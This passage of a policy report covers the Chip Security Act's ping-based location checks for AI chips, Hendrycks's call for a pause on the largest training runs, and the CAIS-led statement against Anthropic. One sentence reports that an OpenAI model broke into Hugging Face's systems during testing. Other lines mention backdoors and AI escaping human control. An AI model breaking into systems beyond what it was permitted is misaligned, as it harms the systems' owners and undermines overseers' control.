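The Fund's preferred method is ping-based location verification. A server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, the chip replies, and the server measures the round trip. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the time sets a limit on the distance:

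maximum distance = (round-trip time ÷ 2) × 200 km per millisecond

If the reply takes 0.8 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 0.4 milliseconds travelling each way, and the chip is within about 80 kilometres (50 miles) of the server. It is usually closer, because cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delay.

A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but cannot make it travel faster than light. Suppose a company is allowed to use a chip in Singapore, and someone moves it to southern China, about 2,000 kilometres away. Its reply to a Singapore server would take at least 20 milliseconds through fibre, or about 13 even by direct radio link. A reply within 0.8 milliseconds therefore rules out China. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of the chip's location, because a congested network may have caused the delay.

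The server also has to verify that the right chip answered. Modern AI chips can prove their identity with a secret cryptographic key, a feature Nvidia already sells for other security purposes. If a smuggler extracted the key, a decoy computer in Singapore could answer for a chip in China. A chip that never connects to the internet won't answer at all, so somebody would have to investigate, and the Fund itself says that BIS lacks the resources to stop smuggling.

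The Fund puts the accuracy of chip location verification at 50 miles. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts it at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Either level of accuracy is enough to tell Singapore from China, but not to show that someone had moved a chip to another warehouse in the same city.

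### The dispute with Nvidia and the trade associations

Nvidia said its chips should have "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." In December 2025, the Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replied that the bill "explicitly forbids" all of these. But the clause it quoted only prevents the bill from being read as *requiring* a mechanism that could hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". It does not ban such mechanisms, and the quoted words do not mention backdoors or spyware.

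The Fund has a better case on the technology. Software that only responds to timing signals cannot read a customer's data or switch off a chip. This also answers the comparison with the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device that let the US government read private messages. But the Fund promises only that the software would create no new *hardware* vulnerabilities, and any program that takes outside messages gives attackers something more to probe. The Fund also reassures customers that the chip's owner would control the software, which is a weakness if the owner is a smuggler.

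On privacy, the Fund points out that operators already monitor each chip's temperature and power use, which can reveal when a company is training a model. A location accurate to 50 miles reveals less, and the government would receive no live feed. This is a good answer to fears of government surveillance, but a less complete one for customers who object to compulsory tracking in principle, since buying a monitoring service is optional.

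The trade associations' strongest claim was that nobody had validated the technology "at a global deployment scale". The Fund called this a catch-22, because the associations opposed the deployment that would have tested the technology. The Fund also noted that Nvidia had called software-based verification "technically feasible to develop" and that prototypes already ran on Nvidia's H100 chips. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, still described the bill's tracking mandates as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible."

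Later events have supported the Fund's position. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that they put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. On November 30, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (young companies that rent out AI computing power) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips and uses communication delays, among other data, to assess where they are. It is now hard to argue that location checks are infeasible,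 though it is still unclear whether they can catch a determined smuggler.

The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, warned that tracking could "make U.S. semiconductor companies less competitive." The Fund replied that without tracking, the government must either restrict exports to whole regions, which pushes buyers towards Chinese suppliers, or approve more exports and accept more smuggling. With tracking, the Fund argued, the government could safely let trusted countries buy more. That argument holds only if the Commerce Department does approve more exports in return, and the Fund offered no evidence that it would.

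The associations also said that many data centres are "air-gapped", or cut off from outside networks, so they could not respond to a ping. The Fund correctly replied that such sites could use audits instead. But Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, points out that "periodic" audits need not be random. An operator who knows when the inspectors are coming can put the chips back in time, which is why nuclear inspectors make short-notice visits. The audit option therefore lets air-gapped sites comply but makes the bill somewhat less effective.

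### Does the Fund want chips that switch themselves off?

On its priorities page, the Fund supports "hardware-level geofencing" so that chips "become unusable if they end up in unauthorized countries." In its defence of the bill, the Fund quoted Nvidia's opposition to kill switches and said it agreed.

The two positions are compatible on the bill itself, because an organisation can support a modest bill while wanting something stronger later. The Fund could also argue that a kill switch lets somebody disable a chip remotely, whereas a geofenced chip would disable itself. That difference matters little to a customer whose chips stop working after a location error. The clause that the Fund relied on also lists both kill switches and geofencing as examples of mechanisms that hinder a chip's function. "Neither do we" is therefore hard to reconcile with the priorities page unless the Fund has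 changed its mind, and it has not announced a change.

This gives Nvidia reasonable grounds for suspicion, though it does not make the company's description of the bill accurate. Foster has already said he intends to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require advanced chips to be licensed to operate and checked before they could connect.

### Allies and the defence bill

The bill has a different political base from SB 1047's. Its supporters include Heritage Action and FDD Action, the lobbying arms of the Heritage Foundation and the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, two hawkish think tanks. In its endorsement, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund thanked House Republicans Bill Huizenga, John Moolenaar and Rick Crawford, and Democrats Raja Krishnamoorthi and Ted Lieu. It also quoted David Sacks, who led the White House's effort against state AI laws, as saying that companies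 "turn a blind eye" to smuggling because "it's profitable".

By mid-July 2026, supporters expected the Senate's version of the fiscal 2027 defence bill to include the Chip Security Act and two related bills, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Senator Banks's office, 2026). The AI Overwatch Act would stop sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment. Beijing denounced the plan (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

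A scandal in November increased the pressure on Nvidia. Huang admitted to an affair, reportedly with an executive at one of Nvidia's customers whom the US government suspects of spying for China. He resigned on November 12, and Nvidia reinstated him 11 days later. By the day he resigned, a proposed amendment to the Senate defence bill already contained chip security requirements (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify*). The scandal probably improved the bill's chances, but it does not explain how the bill got that far.

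Opponents tried to keep the chip measures out of the defence bill. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman from Kansas, called for a "clean" bill that would spare the AI chip industry (Tiahrt, 2026). A similar effort had succeeded in 2025, when Nvidia and the White House got another export bill, the GAIN AI Act, removed from that year's defence package.

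This time the last obstacle among congressional negotiators was Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee. He backed the measures on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include all three. As of December 4, negotiators had not released the final text, which both chambers still have to pass and President Trump has to sign.

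In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, gave up to a 65 percent chance that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace that Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defence bill because he wants its military spending.

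## What did Hendrycks campaign for in 2026?

On November 18, 2026, Hendrycks personally called for an indefinite pause on the largest AI training runs. The same day, CAIS led a coalition of scientists, lawyers and technologists in publishing a statement that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". The Fund is not among the signatories shown on the statement's website.

### A pause on the largest training runs

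Hendrycks made his proposal on a panel about artificial general intelligence at the DealBook Summit, a New York Times conference. According to *DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026), he wanted to stop the biggest training runs but exempt narrow systems, such as voice models and AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure predictor. Companies could still charge customers to use models they had already trained. In the meantime, they could make those models more reliable, fix jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and backdoors (hidden ways to make it misbehave), and help patch critical infrastructure.

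The repairs Hendrycks listed suggest what an indefinite pause would be for, but nobody could use them to decide when training may resume. He discussed the pause as a matter for politicians in Washington, so he presumably expected the government to enforce it. If only American companies had to pause, Chinese developers could catch up, which would undermine the competitiveness that Hendrycks had argued for in *Superintelligence Strategy*.

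Hendrycks said he had once preferred narrow technical rules, but that after years of obstruction by AI companies he had concluded that "a more blunt intervention" was necessary. The veto of SB 1047 fits this account, but SB 53 fits it less well because industry weakened that bill without stopping it.

Hendrycks also said that the midterm elections had shown how strongly voters felt about AI, and that politicians could now discuss a pause openly. He was more confident here than in the newsletter he co-signed that month, which called AI's influence on the congressional results unclear.

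A pause would have downsides, possibly including slower medical progress. According to Hendrycks, frontier companies earn their money from coding, so all except Google assign very few staff to medicine, and some assign one person or nobody. If he is right, a pause would interrupt less medical work inside these companies than the companies suggest when they talk about curing diseases. But hospitals and drug companies also use general models, and they would have to wait longer for better ones.

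### Would it take a surveillance state?

Max Hodak, who co-founded the brain-implant company Neuralink and now runs Science Corporation, objected on the panel that enforcing a ban on AI training would require "an exhaustive surveillance state".

This is a strong objection to a ban on all training, because anyone can train a small model on an ordinary computer. Hendrycks's pause would cover only the biggest runs, which need many thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Few companies have data centres of that size, and inspectors could watch them without watching everyone else. Felix Choussat makes a similar case in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, on CAIS's commentary site AI Frontiers. Choussat proposes that the United States and China give auditors comprehensive access to their major AI companies, instead of waiting for new technology to make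 cheating impossible.

Hodak's objection would become stronger the longer the pause lasted, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computing power. To keep capabilities from advancing during an indefinite pause, a government would have to keep lowering the threshold and inspecting more computers. The chip checks that the Fund supports would help only a little, because they show roughly where a chip is, not what it is computing.

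### The statement on Anthropic

*The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build recursively self-improving AI, meaning AI systems that do the work of building better AI systems, while warning that such AI could concentrate power and escape human control. It also says that Anthropic uses its reputation for safety to attract investors, employees and the public, although the company has "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation".

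According to an introduction above the statement, Anthropic's rivals are in the same race, but the coalition singled out Anthropic because it presents itself as the safety company. The signatories were therefore mainly accusing Anthropic of hypocrisy, and did not claim that its models are more dangerous than its competitors'. One signatory, Thomas Wolf, co-founded Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems during testing.

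CAIS timed the statement for the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. According to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), the share sale was the largest ever, raising more than $81 billion at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion. Investors had very little time to consider the charges, and the record sum suggests that most were not put off.

In its press release *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) said that it had "joined a rare coalition". But six days later, CAIS said in its newsletter that it had led the statement, which fits the CAIS email addresses on the statement's website.

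By then more than 1,000 people had signed, including the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Lee Glashow, the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, three Fields Medal-winning mathematicians, and the Harvard law professors Lawrence Lessig and Laurence Tribe. Many of the signatories are eminent in fields that give them no special knowledge of Anthropic, but others know the industry well, such as Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, and Gretchen Krueger, a former OpenAI researcher.

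The coalition was also unusually mixed. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, signed alongside the founders of PauseAI, who want development to stop. "People in this coalition disagree on almost everything", Hendrycks said, as quoted in *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026).

That may be why the statement contains no specific request to government. It ends by urging people to "reject" Anthropic's attempt to gain power, but does not mention a pause, a bill or a regulator. Verdon and PauseAI could hardly have agreed on any of these. The signatures show legislators that many people distrust Anthropic, but not what those people want done about it, so they are not evidence of support for Hendrycks's pause.

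### Does the evidence support the charges?

The charge about safety pledges has the best support. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing catastrophic risks, used to define levels of AI capability and the protections each required. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the protections in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026.

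Anthropic argued that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because a company that stops alone may fall behind, which would itself be bad for safety. Semafor's *anthropic eases ai safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". This is a reasonable argument about strategy, but Anthropic had competitors when it made the pledge, and a promise to pause means little if the company drops it once pausing would put it at a disadvantage. The word "quietly" is unfair, however, since Anthropic published the new policy and its executives explained it to the press.

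The evidence on lobbying is more mixed. CAIS said that Anthropic had lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. Anthropic did ask for SB 1047 to be narrowed in 2024, but it later told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and it endorsed SB 53 outright.

A federal bill that Anthropic had drafted leaked in October 2026. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called it stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, doubted that it was better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would have preempted. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the company had turned its published proposals into legislative language because federal policymakers wanted to see how they would look as a bill. He added that the draft left out some things Anthropic wanted, partly because the company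 was still working out how to put newer ideas into law (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). That may be true, but by offering Congress the draft, Anthropic showed that it was prepared to accept the removal of state protections.

CAIS's remaining charge was that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement but presents it to investors as a core advantage. A company can sincerely believe that a technology is both dangerous and profitable, but critics told McQue (2026), in *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, that the share listing would test whether Anthropic will give up some profit when it conflicts with safety.

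### Defenders and other critics

Anthropic had defended itself on several of these points before the statement came out. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that in September, as Anthropic prepared to list its shares, a spokesperson said the world would benefit if the industry found a "lawful, verifiable way to work together" on pacing the release of powerful models. This does not answer the charge of racing, because Anthropic can support a joint slowdown and still build as fast as it can until one exists.

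In October, Mowshowitz judged Anthropic less harshly than the coalition did. He credited it with bold stands taken at substantial cost, an unusual governance structure and a relatively strong safety culture, though he thought the culture was still inadequate. In his view, a company can be the best available option and still not be good enough. The statement doesn't compare companies in this way, though the comparison matters to anyone choosing where to work or whose model to buy.

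Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and signed the statement, made a narrower argument the next day in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, posted under his username (So8res, 2026). He was unsure whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone if you think you can do it more safely than your rivals. But he argued that anyone who builds it for that reason must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to force the choice. By this standard, Anthropic's political conduct matters more than its internal policies.

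### Why Hendrycks distrusts the companies

Hendrycks has a more philosophical reason for distrust. In September, he warned in *Suicidal Compassion* (Hendrycks, 2026) that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a universe full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to create it. Utilitarians believe the right action is the one that produces the most wellbeing overall. If AIs can be happy and could exist in enormous numbers, their total wellbeing might outweigh everything humanity would lose.

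He raised the same worry in his comment on the statement, warning against a company persuading itself that "its own dominance is the greater good". On this view, a company's good intentions are no reassurance, because they would be its justification for the gamble. The argument's weak point is its inference from what some employees believe to what their companies do. Competition and money explain the race just as well, and a utilitarian also has reason to be careful, since an AI that escaped human control might not create a happy cosmos.

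### Amodei's alternative

Dario Amodei also wants the government to restrain AI development, though he opposes a general pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published the same month, he proposed a law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies and government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

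The plans differ mainly when nobody has shown that a training run is dangerous. Amodei's would let the company go ahead once it had met the testing requirements, while Hendrycks's would still stop the largest runs. Amodei's plan therefore depends on tests that can detect danger in time and on officials willing to act on the results against very rich companies. Hendrycks's relies less on tests but would also stop harmless runs. Because a government cannot block a training run it does not know about, Hodak's objection applies to both plans, though less to Amodei's.

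The two men agree on more than the statement suggests. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause because it thought one company stopping alone would not be useful, and the same reasoning supports a rule that binds every company.

The Trump adviser David Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", which resembles the coalition's charge of "self-serving regulation". But the waiting period would hurt the leading companies most, including Anthropic.

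### Hendrycks's own ties to AI companies

Michael Barbaro, who moderated the DealBook panel, said Hendrycks had advised several AI companies on safety until hours earlier. Hendrycks had started advising xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in 2023 and Scale AI in 2024, both for token pay.

xAI competes with Anthropic, so these ties matter. A statement with so many prominent signatories takes time to organise, and Hendrycks was almost certainly working on it while he still advised other AI companies. CAIS's president, Devin Kim, is a former xAI leader, and Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI, signed the statement. Anthropic's defenders could reasonably ask why the coalition had singled out one of xAI's rivals.

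None of this shows that Hendrycks acted for xAI. The pause he supports would also stop xAI's largest training runs, and signatories such as Soares and the leaders of PauseAI have no evident reason to favour the company. Giving up the roles removed the conflict from then on, much as giving up his stake in Gray Swan had done in 2024. He would have been in a stronger position if he had given them up before work on the statement began.

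### New audiences for CAIS

CAIS has also been trying to reach people who do not follow AI policy. In October 2026 the Center for AI Safety (2026) announced it had launched three initiatives in a week, aimed at online creators, the music industry and Hollywood. It wanted the initiatives to raise awareness of AI risk and increase public pressure for regulation.

The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Newsroom* reports that Rochelle Nadhiri, a former Robinhood and Meta executive, joined as head of public engagement to turn safety research into stories for a general audience. It also lists an "AI wage loss dashboard" that combines figures on job cuts attributed to AI with average salaries to estimate the loss per person in each state. Lost wages are easier to picture than human extinction, the subject of CAIS's best-known statement, and they give people with no interest in superintelligence a reason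 to want regulation.

These campaigns suit a charity because CAIS can generally tell the public that AI is dangerous and needs regulation and leave the Fund to ask Congress for specific laws.

CAIS set up another organisation, the Frontier Security Institute, for a much smaller audience. Like the Fund, the institute works from Washington. CAIS describes its job as a "translation layer" between frontier AI development and the national security establishment, which suggests that it briefs officials rather than lobbies for bills. CAIS announced the institute along with Kim's appointment as president.

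Hendrycks's other campaigns may be awkward for the institute. Defence and intelligence officials who want the best available models may not welcome advice from an organisation whose director wants to stop companies from training better ones.
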